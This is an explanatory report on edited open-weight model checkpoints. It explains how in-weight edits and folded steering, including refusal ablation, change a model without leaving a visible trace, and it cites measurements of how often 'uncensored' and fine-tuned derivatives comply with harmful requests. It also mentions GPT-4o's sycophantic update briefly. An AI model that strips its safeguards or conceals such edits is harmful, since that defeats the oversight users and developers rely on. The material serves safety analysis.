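# Edited Open-Weight Models Published as Ordinary Checkpoints: What Happens to Their Safety

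## Open-weight checkpoints and where their safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models open source, although most of their developers don't publish the training data or training code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

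According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits of open models include letting small developers adapt them to under-resourced languages and letting people with sensitive data run them on their own machines. The best open models are also not far behind the closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

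A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can edit them and publish the result as ordinary model files, and the original developer cannot prevent this or reliably detect it. What happens to the developer's safeguards then depends largely on whether they are in the weight files, released alongside them, or kept at the company.

### What a checkpoint contains

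A checkpoint is a model's saved weights, together with the small files a program needs to load them. The usual place to find one is the Hub, the largest public website for sharing models. The company Hugging Face owns the Hub and maintains Transformers, a standard software library for running models. *Loading models*, part of the library's documentation, describes an architecture as a model's skeleton and a checkpoint as the weights for that skeleton.

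The weights are by far the largest part. They are stored as matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), each named for its place in the network. One checkpoint in the documentation takes up about 29 gigabytes across six files, with an index that shows which file holds each matrix. The common file format is safetensors. According to docs.rs' *safetensors*, each file starts with a header that lists every matrix's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The header entries don't record how the numbers were produced.

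The configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, and turns each into an index number. Chat models also come with a chat template, which converts a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show who is speaking. The two example models in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* descend from the same Mistral model but need different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

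One function call loads a checkpoint from the Hub or from a folder on the user's own disk. The library reads the configuration, builds a model of the right shape, and copies the checkpoint's numbers into it. An altered matrix loads in the same way as the developer's original, provided that its name and shape match. No step compares the numbers with the original or establishes who produced them. Hugging Face's *Philosophy* describes matching calls that save and publish a model, so an altered model can be published in the same form as the original. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* lists many other projects that use the same weight format, including text-generation-webui, a program for running language models on one's own computer through a browser page.

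Existing security checks protect the user's computer from malicious code. An older file format, pickle, could run hidden code during loading. Safetensors files hold only numbers, so loading one cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The Hub also scans every repository for malware. None of these measures protects against a model with a false fact written into it, because the edit only changes the numbers slightly and leaves the file valid.

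### How one released model becomes many

A derivative is a model made from another model, and there are several common ways to make one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on more data, to suit it to a task or improve it generally. An adapter is a small, separate file of extra weights that a user can load alongside the model or permanently fold into it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without any training.

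Knowledge editing is a less familiar group of methods for changing chosen facts in a model with few examples and little or no training. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with older techniques. Full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples and can alter every weight. LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, needs hundreds of examples, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds about 1% more weights. ROME, a widely used editing method, needs one example per fact and changes a single matrix in one layer. It adds no weights, so the edited model is as large and as fast as before.

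Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged and keep the new fact in a separate memory or in the prompt. Such a runtime edit disappears when the extra code or text is absent. An in-weight edit, the kind that ROME makes, changes the weights themselves and needs no extra software afterwards. An adapter can be published separately or merged into the base weights. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching page, advises beginners to publish the adapter by itself, partly because this keeps it separate from the base weights. A merged copy is more convenient because users deploy only one thing, but it no longer keeps the addition separate from the original.

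### Which safeguards travel with the file

Developers can put protections in four places, and a download carries only some of them.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | In the downloaded file? | How it can fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge left out in pretraining | Nowhere: the weights lack it | Yes, as an absence | New training or a document in the prompt supplies it |
| Trained refusal of harmful requests | The weights | Yes | Further training or a weight edit weakens it |
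| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program or second model | No, though a developer may publish one alongside | The person running the model leaves it out |
| Monitoring, account controls, recall | The provider's servers and staff | No | It ends at the moment of download |

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Developers can remove hazardous material from that text beforehand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this filtering among the most durable defences available, because no later user can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and has a direct interest in open release. However, *Open Technical Problems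 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions on the subject effectively once researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering also seems to suit whole technical fields better than habits of behaviour.

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, and this behavior is stored in the same weight matrices as the model's useful abilities. Every copy therefore includes it, and anyone who can retrain or edit those matrices can weaken it. According to Casper and colleagues, the standard methods of training refusal fail after only dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode refusal. They call safety training the only mitigation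 that still applies after release, which seems about right for anything the model did learn. By their own account the claim is slightly too strong, since knowledge left out of pretraining also stays out of an unmodified copy.

Filters screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. A company can run them for every customer on its own service. OpenAI's real-time API has a moderation system built in, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard, described in heise's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*, is a classification model that developers download and set up themselves. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily run it without such a filter. Tse and colleagues still think filters are worth publishing because they help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated abusers.

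The remaining protections depend on people at the provider, who watch for abuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw models. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. At release, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models and that it would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. It added that businesses would in some contexts have to build their own versions of the protections included in its hosted products.

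A website such as the Hub can delete a model's page, which hinders casual misusers, but copies elsewhere keep working. A repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override the safeguards there too, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

### From release to application: an invented chain

Suppose a company filters the pretraining data for a chat model with eight billion weights, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and releases it with a long test report. A consultant downloads the model and uses an editing tool to update a dozen facts, including the recommended dose of a medicine. The tool writes the changes into a few of the model's weight matrices. The consultant tests the edited model on those facts and some unrelated questions, then uploads it with a two-line description. The tool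 and its records stay on the consultant's laptop.

A hobbyist finds the upload and quantises it from 16 bits per weight to 4, which shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The hobbyist uploads this copy under a new name. A small firm chooses it because it runs on a cheap server, and builds an app where people who look after elderly relatives type questions into a text box.

The hazardous knowledge is presumably still missing. The refusal training may or may not have survived the edit and the rounding. A filter exists only if the firm installed one. The company that trained the model does not know the app exists.

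Everyone after the consultant lacks four things that the consultant had:

- The edit log, with the facts that changed, their old and new versions, and the matrices involved.
- The intended scope. The consultant meant to change twelve facts, but the file has no mark where the change was supposed to stop, so nobody downstream can tell a side effect from a purpose.
- The test results for the edited model. The company's published report is still available, but it describes a different set of weights.
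- The off-switch. A user can end a runtime edit by removing the extra code. Here the new values have overwritten the old ones, and undoing the edit means finding the exact original release and starting again from there.

The recipients differ in how much they can find out about the edit. The hobbyist has the edited weights at full precision and, knowing which release they came from, could subtract the original weights to see which matrices differ. This is much harder for the firm, because rounding has changed nearly every number. The app's users see only the answers. Youssef and colleagues give a similar ordering for malicious edits, rating vulnerability as low for model creators and fine-tuners, medium for direct users, and high for people who merely come across a model's output. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, though the reasons for them are plausible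 enough.

The chain would look the same from the outside if the consultant had deliberately inserted a false dose. Youssef and colleagues imagine a publisher who offers a model as a better news summariser. The model may be better at summarising news and also contain edits that push a political view. Hubs do not check that a publisher used the procedure it describes, let alone that it made no other changes.

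A conscientious publisher could pass on most of the missing information in a model card, the description page that accompanies a model. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks for training details, datasets and evaluation results, and provides a field where publishers themselves name the model they started from. The Hub then classifies the relationship as one of four types (finetune, adapter, quantized or merge), none of which is specific to an edit like the consultant's. Cards are also optional. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on the Hub and found no card for about a third of them. Existing cards tend to get shorter with each generation of derivatives.

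*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual safety figures for open models, such as how often a model declines unsafe prompts, cover only the version the developer released. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, and concluded that even then it stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. That is useful evidence about how much harm a well-equipped attacker could do with those weights, but it doesn't show whether a particular descendant still declines a dangerous request or gives the right dose. People at the end of a chain like the consultant's need to know which of the original safety properties still hold, and who, if anyone, could check.

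## How an edit becomes part of the weights

A recipient can remove a runtime edit or a separate adapter, whereas an in-weight edit arrives as part of an ordinary checkpoint. However, a line or two of algebra can convert some runtime edits exactly into in-weight edits, so a change designed as a removable add-on can become a permanent part of a model.

### Runtime edits, adapters and in-weight edits

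*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, an editor that leaves the base model unchanged. SERAC stores edits as text in a separate memory, and a small classifier scores whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second small model answers the question using that edit. For example, if the memory contains an entry naming Boris Johnson as the UK prime minister, a question about who leads the British government goes to the second model together with that entry, while a question about a mountain goes to the base model. If the memory is empty, every question goes to the base model.

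GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, puts the memory inside the model's computation. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. GRACE wraps one layer and keeps a codebook of stored activations, each with a replacement and a radius. When a new activation falls within the radius of a stored one, GRACE passes the replacement to the next layer. Otherwise the layer works as before. GRACE made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model with 137 codebook entries. In a separate speed test, it made the same kind of model 1.32 times slower. A user can detach the codebook, inspect which predictions come from which entry, and undo edits without changing the weights. Youssef and colleagues place a later editor, WISE, in the same memory-based family.

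Activation steering is another kind of runtime edit. Extra code changes the activations while the model runs, usually by shifting them along a direction that researchers have linked to a behaviour, such as giving truthful or brief answers.

A LoRA adapter stores its addition to a weight matrix as two much thinner matrices. Merging multiplies them and adds the product to the original matrix, which turns the adapter into an in-weight edit.

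The best-known in-weight editors are ROME, MEMIT and MEND. ROME and MEMIT directly calculate a change to chosen matrices. MEND uses a helper network, which the user must first train to turn a requested correction into a weight update. This training takes time, but the edits are then fast. According to Youssef and colleagues, MEND changes ten facts in a Llama model with seven billion weights in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. The helper network is not part of the edited model, which runs without it.

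The table combines Youssef and colleagues' figures for LoRA, full fine-tuning and the in-weight editors with the descriptions of SERAC and GRACE above.

| Method | Kind | Weights added | Base weights changed | Extra work at run time | What the publisher ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Runtime | Two small networks | None | A scope check on every input | Base model, edit memory, both networks, code |
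| GRACE | Runtime | 0.35% in one test | None | 1.32 times slower in one test | Base model, codebook, code |
| LoRA | Adapter | About 1% | None until merging | Some until merging | Base model and adapter, or one merged checkpoint |
| MEND | In-weight | None | Up to 4% | None | One checkpoint |
| ROME | In-weight | None | Up to 1% | None | One checkpoint |
| MEMIT | In-weight | None | Up to 3.4% | None | One checkpoint |
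| Full fine-tuning | Retraining | None | 100% | None | One checkpoint |

The last four rows look the same to a recipient. Youssef and colleagues add that the unchanged speed makes it harder for users to tell an edited fact from one the model learned in pretraining.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) partly to test an idea about where language models keep facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early open model, prompts such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They then scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject and restored single pieces of the original computation, to see which pieces brought the right answer back. Over 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one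 feed-forward block in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring an attention block there recovered at most 1.6. (Attention blocks move information between tokens, whereas feed-forward blocks process each token separately.)

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the second, $W$, as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in as the key, and the product $Wk$ comes out as the value, carrying what the model recalls about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris then means finding a new matrix that returns a new value for one key and disturbs the other lookups as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

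$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{\ast} - Wk^{\ast})(C^{-1}k^{\ast})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^{\ast})^{\top}k^{\ast}}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $W$ is the original matrix and $W'$ the edited one.
- $k^{\ast}$ is the subject's key. ROME gets it by running the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the activations.
- $v^{\ast}$ is the value that leads the model to give the new answer. An optimisation finds it, with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what sort of thing the subject is. The weights stay fixed during this search.
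- $C$ summarises the keys already in use. It is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over many keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, and a row times a column gives a single number.

The difference $v^{\ast} - Wk^{\ast}$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix now returns. The numerator turns this gap into a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The denominator is a number that scales this matrix to the right size. Multiplying both sides by $k^{\ast}$ cancels the fraction and leaves $W'k^{\ast} = v^{\ast}$.

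A case with two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $k^{\ast} = (1,0)$ and $v^{\ast} = (0,1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

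The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, which was the aim. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$, so the edit has not affected it.

The edit leaves that second key's output unchanged only because the key is at right angles to the first. A key such as $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points partly in the same direction as $k^{\ast}$, used to return itself and now returns $(0, 1.4)$, a change 60% as large as the one for $k^{\ast}$. In a real model, the keys for similar subjects overlap, so an edit to one subject tends to have side effects on similar ones.

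The matrix $C$ limits the damage to existing facts. Suppose that $k^{\ast} = (1,1)$ and that existing keys use the second dimension much more heavily than the first, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$. If $C$ were the identity, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would each receive half of the edit. With the real $C$, they receive 90% and 10%. Most of the edit therefore falls on the direction that fewer existing facts depend on, though some of it still affects the other.

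Meng and colleagues measured the leakage with false statements to which the model had assigned low probability, such as that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. Across 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL, each with a single edit, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still correct, it remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. MEND in its standard form did much worse, at 65.4% for rephrased prompts and 37.9% for neighbours. After MEND changed Curie's field, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, which did not happen with ROME.

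ROME edits one fact at a time, while its follow-up, MEMIT, can make many edits at once. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about which city the Space Needle is in doesn't change its answer when someone names the city and asks for the landmark. A model edited to give a new dose for a medicine could presumably give the right dose when asked about the medicine and still answer incorrectly when a question starts from the dose.

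### Folding a steering operation into a matrix

A fact edit changes the answer to one kind of question, whereas steering usually targets a general habit. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless habit of giving shorter answers and derived how a runtime operation becomes part of the weights.

They first needed a direction for brevity. They ran each model on prompts that called for brief answers and on prompts that called for long ones, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector $d$. For any activation vector $h$, the number $d^{\top}h$ measures how far $h$ points along $d$. Steering code can strengthen that part of the activation as the model runs:

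$$h' = h + a\,d(d^{\top}h)$$

Here $a$ sets the strength of the edit. With $a = 0.5$, the part of $h$ along $d$ becomes 1.5 times as large, and the part at right angles to $d$ stays the same.

The activation $h$ is itself the output of a matrix. Each block of the network multiplies some internal activations $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Writing $Wz$ in place of $h$ gives

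$$h' = Wz + a\,dd^{\top}Wz = (W + a\,dd^{\top}W)\,z$$

Nothing inside the brackets depends on the user's input. An editor can therefore calculate the new matrix once, save it in place of the old one, and throw the steering code away:

$$W' = W + a\,dd^{\top}W$$

If $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, $d = (1,0)$ and $a = 0.5$, the top-left entry changes from 1 to 1.5 and the other entries stay the same. In a real model, $d$ has thousands of non-zero entries, so nearly every number in the matrix changes slightly.

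Glass and colleagues folded the brevity direction into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They varied the strength by layer because a uniform $a = 1$ had produced degenerate text in early trials. On 300 prompts that already asked for a very brief summary, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The size of the drop varied by model. One Llama model's answers went from about 170 tokens to 85, while Qwen3-14B's were already short and went from 31 to 17.

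This kind of edit can only scale the component along $d$ that a model's activations already have. If they have none, $d^{\top}Wz$ is zero and the edit has no effect. Refusal ablation is an edit of this kind, with a negative $a$ and a direction associated with declining requests.

### Why a constant offset needs a bias

Another common form of steering adds the same vector $c$ to the activations, whatever their values. A matrix alone can't do this. The edited matrix would have to satisfy $W'z = Wz + c$ for every $z$, and at $z = 0$ that holds only if $c = 0$.

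Some layers have a bias, a vector $b$ that the layer adds after multiplying by the matrix. In those layers, $c$ can be added to the bias, because $Wz + b + c$ is the same layer with a bias of $b + c$. Llama and many other recent models leave out these biases by default. Without a bias, an approximation may still be good enough, since the edited matrix only has to give roughly the right result on inputs that actually occur.

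In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) turned written instructions into weight changes. They ran the small open model Gemma 3 1B on a set of examples with and without the instruction in the prompt, and compared the activations at each layer. They averaged the differences to get a constant vector, and used a least-squares fit to get a change to a weight matrix. Their general method puts the vector in a bias, but when they taught Gemma made-up key-value pairs, they put the vector in a weight matrix instead.

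The patched model was then tested without the instruction. It recalled every pair when there were four or fewer, and 91% when there were 32. Accuracy dropped significantly when the questions followed a different template from the training examples, so the edit had partly captured the wording. On naming countries' capitals, the patched model reached only 47.6%, against 79.0% with the instruction in the prompt. The conversion is still rough, but it turns an instruction that anyone could read in the prompt into a change to the weights, which contain no text to read.

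### What newer folding methods add

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *Steer2Edit* that ordinary steering treats every part of a network alike, although only a small share of the parts may be responsible for a given behaviour. Steering all of them disturbs unrelated abilities. *Steer2Edit* instead calculates a separate edit for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and each neuron in the feed-forward blocks.

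For each component, Steer2Edit compares the steering direction with the component's output for an average input. The comparison gives a score between −1 and 1. Components with scores near zero get no edit. The method strengthens those that already push in the desired direction and weakens those that push against it, by an amount that grows with the score. The edit itself has rank one, like ROME's. With $d$ as the component's steering direction scaled to length one and $\lambda$ as the strength, it works out as

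$$\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}d\rVert}\,dd^{\top}W$$

This is the brevity formula again, with a different $a$ for each component. The method's real addition is the rule for choosing the strengths.

The rule seems to help. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best runtime steering method in the comparison by 17.2% on refusing disguised harmful requests, 9.8% on preferring truthful answers and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning that models write before answering. Its edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while its edits for shorter reasoning changed neurons across many layers. Folded edits therefore have no standard location, and looking for changes in a single matrix, as with ROME, would miss most of an edit for shorter reasoning.

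Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, fold a more flexible operation. A constant vector pushes every activation the same way, even one that already has the desired property. WAQS makes the push depend on the activation $x$. It trains a score for the behaviour that includes squared terms:

$$f(x) = x^{\top}Px + q^{\top}x + r$$

The matrix $P$, the vector $q$ and the number $r$ come from training on examples with and without the behaviour. The score rises fastest in the direction $2Px + q$, so the steering step moves $x$ that way by some strength $\alpha$:

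$$x' = x + \alpha(2Px + q) = (I + 2\alpha P)x + \alpha q$$

The result is a matrix times $x$ plus a constant. If $x$ came from a layer with matrix $W$ and bias $b$, the whole step folds into that layer:

$$W' = (I + 2\alpha P)W, \qquad b' = (I + 2\alpha P)b + \alpha q$$

The simpler methods are special cases. Setting $2\alpha P = a\,dd^{\top}$ and $q = 0$ gives the brevity edit, and setting $P = 0$ gives the constant offset.

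On a test of common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B gave truthful answers 41.6% of the time with WAQS and 38.1% with a constant push based on a simpler score. When Zhu and Khalili replaced WAQS's varying push with its average, the figure fell to 38.6%, so most of the gain came from varying the push.

For smooth scores, the steering step is provably a matrix plus a constant only if the score is quadratic or simpler. With a more complicated score, code has to recompute the step as the model runs. It also matters where the steering is applied. Steering the output of a single block folds exactly into the weights, but applying WAQS to the whole residual stream generally still needs code, because the stream passes from one layer to the next by plain addition, with no matrix to fold the step into.

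Speed is a weak reason to fold simple steering into the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original and folded models both generated 2,636.7 tokens per second, while the fastest runtime steering method generated 2,629.1, about 0.3% fewer. Convenience is a better reason. Zhu and Khalili stress that the folded model is a standard checkpoint that works with existing serving and quantisation software without custom code. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about software that expects a fixed computation.

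### No visible part and no off-switch

After folding, the file usually contains matrices with the same names and shapes as before. The exception is an added bias, which would appear as an extra entry in the file header if the original architecture had none. Hartvigsen and colleagues argued in 2022 that direct weight edits make it hard to trace what someone has done to a model, and offered GRACE's readable codebook as an alternative. Sun and colleagues, whose method writes into the weights, warn that edited models may circulate without clear provenance and ask publishers to document them.

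Folding also removes the strength $a$ as a setting, which someone running steering code could set to zero to turn the edit off. Further training can bring the old behaviour back, as Glass and colleagues found, but it leaves the edit itself almost unchanged.

Without the original release to go back to, reversal takes information that the file doesn't contain. An editor who kept a record of $d$ and $a$ could recover the old matrix, apart from rounding errors, as

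$$W = W' - \frac{a}{1+a}\,dd^{\top}W'$$

Even this fails at $a = -1$, where the edit has erased everything along $d$ and the formula divides by zero. A recipient with only the edited numbers cannot tell that the matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in the worked example used to be the identity, since infinitely many other matrices could have led to it.

However, trained matrices are less arbitrary than that, and a simple edit can leave a statistical trace. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo ROME edits without the original weights or any description of the edit. They used singular value decomposition to break the edited matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Because ROME makes the new answer unusually prominent, they expected the edit to be among the largest pieces, and they removed up to 15 of these. They tested 310 single-fact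 edits on each model. At the best setting, the original answer came back in about 94% of cases on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5.

The difference between models probably reflects how clearly the edit stands out. On GPT2-XL the largest piece was almost parallel to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, but on Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20. Removing the new answer was also easier than recovering the old one. On Llama 3, at the best setting, the edited answer survived in about 6% of cases, and the model gave some third answer in roughly another 14%. A user therefore doesn't strictly need the original to undo a simple fact edit, at least when they know which matrix to treat. But the repair is approximate. It removes some of the developer's own matrix along with the edit, and it produces new weights that neither the developer nor the editor has tested.

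## Which of the base model's safety properties survive an edit

An edit can remove one of a base model's safety properties and leave the others almost untouched. Refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests, is the property that researchers measure most and editors most often remove. The model also has an internal signal that a request is harmful, and refusal withholds whatever hazardous knowledge the model has. Accuracy and judgment in everyday decisions matter for safety too, since people act on a model's answers. Most of the evidence comes from models whose makers removed refusal on purpose or fine-tuned them for harmless tasks, so it bears only indirectly on an edit like the consultant's dozen-fact edit.

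### Declining harmful requests

The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of declining. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, measured it on models that other people had modified and published. A search of the Hub for words such as "uncensored" found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads by September 2025. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the collection probably contains some models tuned mainly for fiction.

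Sokhansanj picked 20 modified models to cover the main families and sizes that run on high-end consumer hardware, and five unmodified ones for comparison. Each model got the same 50 requests, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulation. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided well-known test sets because people who modify models may have trained them on those sets. GPT-5 then classified the answers. On 300 answers that Sokhansanj also labelled by hand, the two sets of labels matched 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Llama 3.3 70B's labels matched Sokhansanj's only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge could have changed the results a lot.

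Counting partial answers as compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the five unmodified models, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Compliance with requests for biased content rose least. Model size made no consistent difference.

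The gap of about 60 points doesn't measure the effect of any particular edit, because Sokhansanj did not pair each modified model with its original, and the modified models' makers had used several methods, including refusal ablation, further fine-tuning and merging. Some of the 50 requests also test compliance with Chinese rules on social stability or the labelling of deepfakes, and an answer that breaks those rules may be ordinary political speech elsewhere.

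A narrower test gave similar results. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, described the pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Testers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. Two of the models were community builds whose makers had removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This is a very small sample, but Sokhansanj's most compliant model also answered nearly everything.

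In the pilot, only 57% of answers across all 27 models were full refusals. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the request stated a research purpose instead of an openly harmful one, with the same technical content. An edit that removes refusal therefore removes a safeguard that was already partial and depended heavily on the user's stated purpose.

Another 15% of answers in the pilot warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. A simple search for refusal phrases would count many of these as refusals. It is also a common mistake to count every other answer as harmful, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still help nobody do harm. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) applied two automatic judges to the answers that weren't refusals from 42 models edited to remove refusal. One judge labelled 75.1% of these answers harmful and the other 55.8%. Together with the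 study's other figures, these rates imply that the edited models still declined about a third of the requests, and that they gave harmful answers to about 51% of all requests by one judge and 38% by the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also found that estimates of harmful compliance depend strongly on the judge when answers are borderline.

Sokhansanj's 80% is best read as a measure of how often models comply, and the share of answers that would help someone commit a crime is probably lower. How much refusal an edit removes also varies with the base model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that models that received safety training during pretraining keep more of their refusal behavior.

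### Refusal lost by accident

Refusal can also weaken when nobody intends it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in a 2023 paper on fine-tuning safety-trained models. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as a rise in harmful answers from under 5% to over 40% after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. The copies of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for *HyperSafe* gave harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of test requests. One possible explanation is that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning teaches a model to start every answer helpfully, it may go on to comply with harmful requests too.

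Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, measured how fine-tuning affected five models' responses to harmful requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of four tasks, with 9,000 examples per task: sorting news articles by topic, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. They then gave every copy three public sets of harmful requests, and a moderation model counted the harmful answers. The figures below are averages over the three sets and, after fine-tuning, over the four tasks.

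| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| All five | 32.2% | 39.9% |

The three Qwen models account for most of the increase. GLM-4-9B's rate barely changed, and two of the four tasks slightly lowered it. The increase also depended on the task. Training on film reviews raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 28.6% to 53.3%, while training on sentence pairs raised it only to 35.0%. There is no apparent reason why film reviews would be worse for safety than sentence pairs, so a developer would have had to test to find this out.

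The rates before fine-tuning look high for models that have learned to refuse, probably in part because of the judge. Wang and colleagues had a second judge check a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. It counted 56 harmful answers in 2,400 before fine-tuning and 80 after, or roughly 2% and 3%. The first judge also found an increase, but its rates were more than ten times higher. It therefore seems fairly certain that the rate rose, but unclear by how many percentage points.

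Researchers made these fine-tunes for an experiment. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead examined fine-tunes that other people had published on the Hub. It scored derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. On average, the eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the base model.

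That average is a poor guide to what a typical user would download. It includes the pretrained model, which never had the safety training, and a copy with its refusal deliberately removed. The other six are fine-tunes, which lost a mean of 3.3 points and a median of 2.5. One lost 14.2 points, and another scored 6.2 points better than the base model. Han and Takahashi also chose some derivatives because their makers meant them to be unsafe, so not all of the loss is accidental. The four Qwen derivatives were no less safe on average. They mainly got worse by refusing more harmless requests.

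Both the experiments and the audit show that fine-tuning has unpredictable effects on refusal. Most fine-tuned models lose a little of the base model's refusal behavior, a few lose a lot, and some lose none. The model's new purpose doesn't predict how much it will lose. The small firm in the earlier example could find out only by running its own tests on the exact checkpoint it planned to use.

### Recognising harm internally

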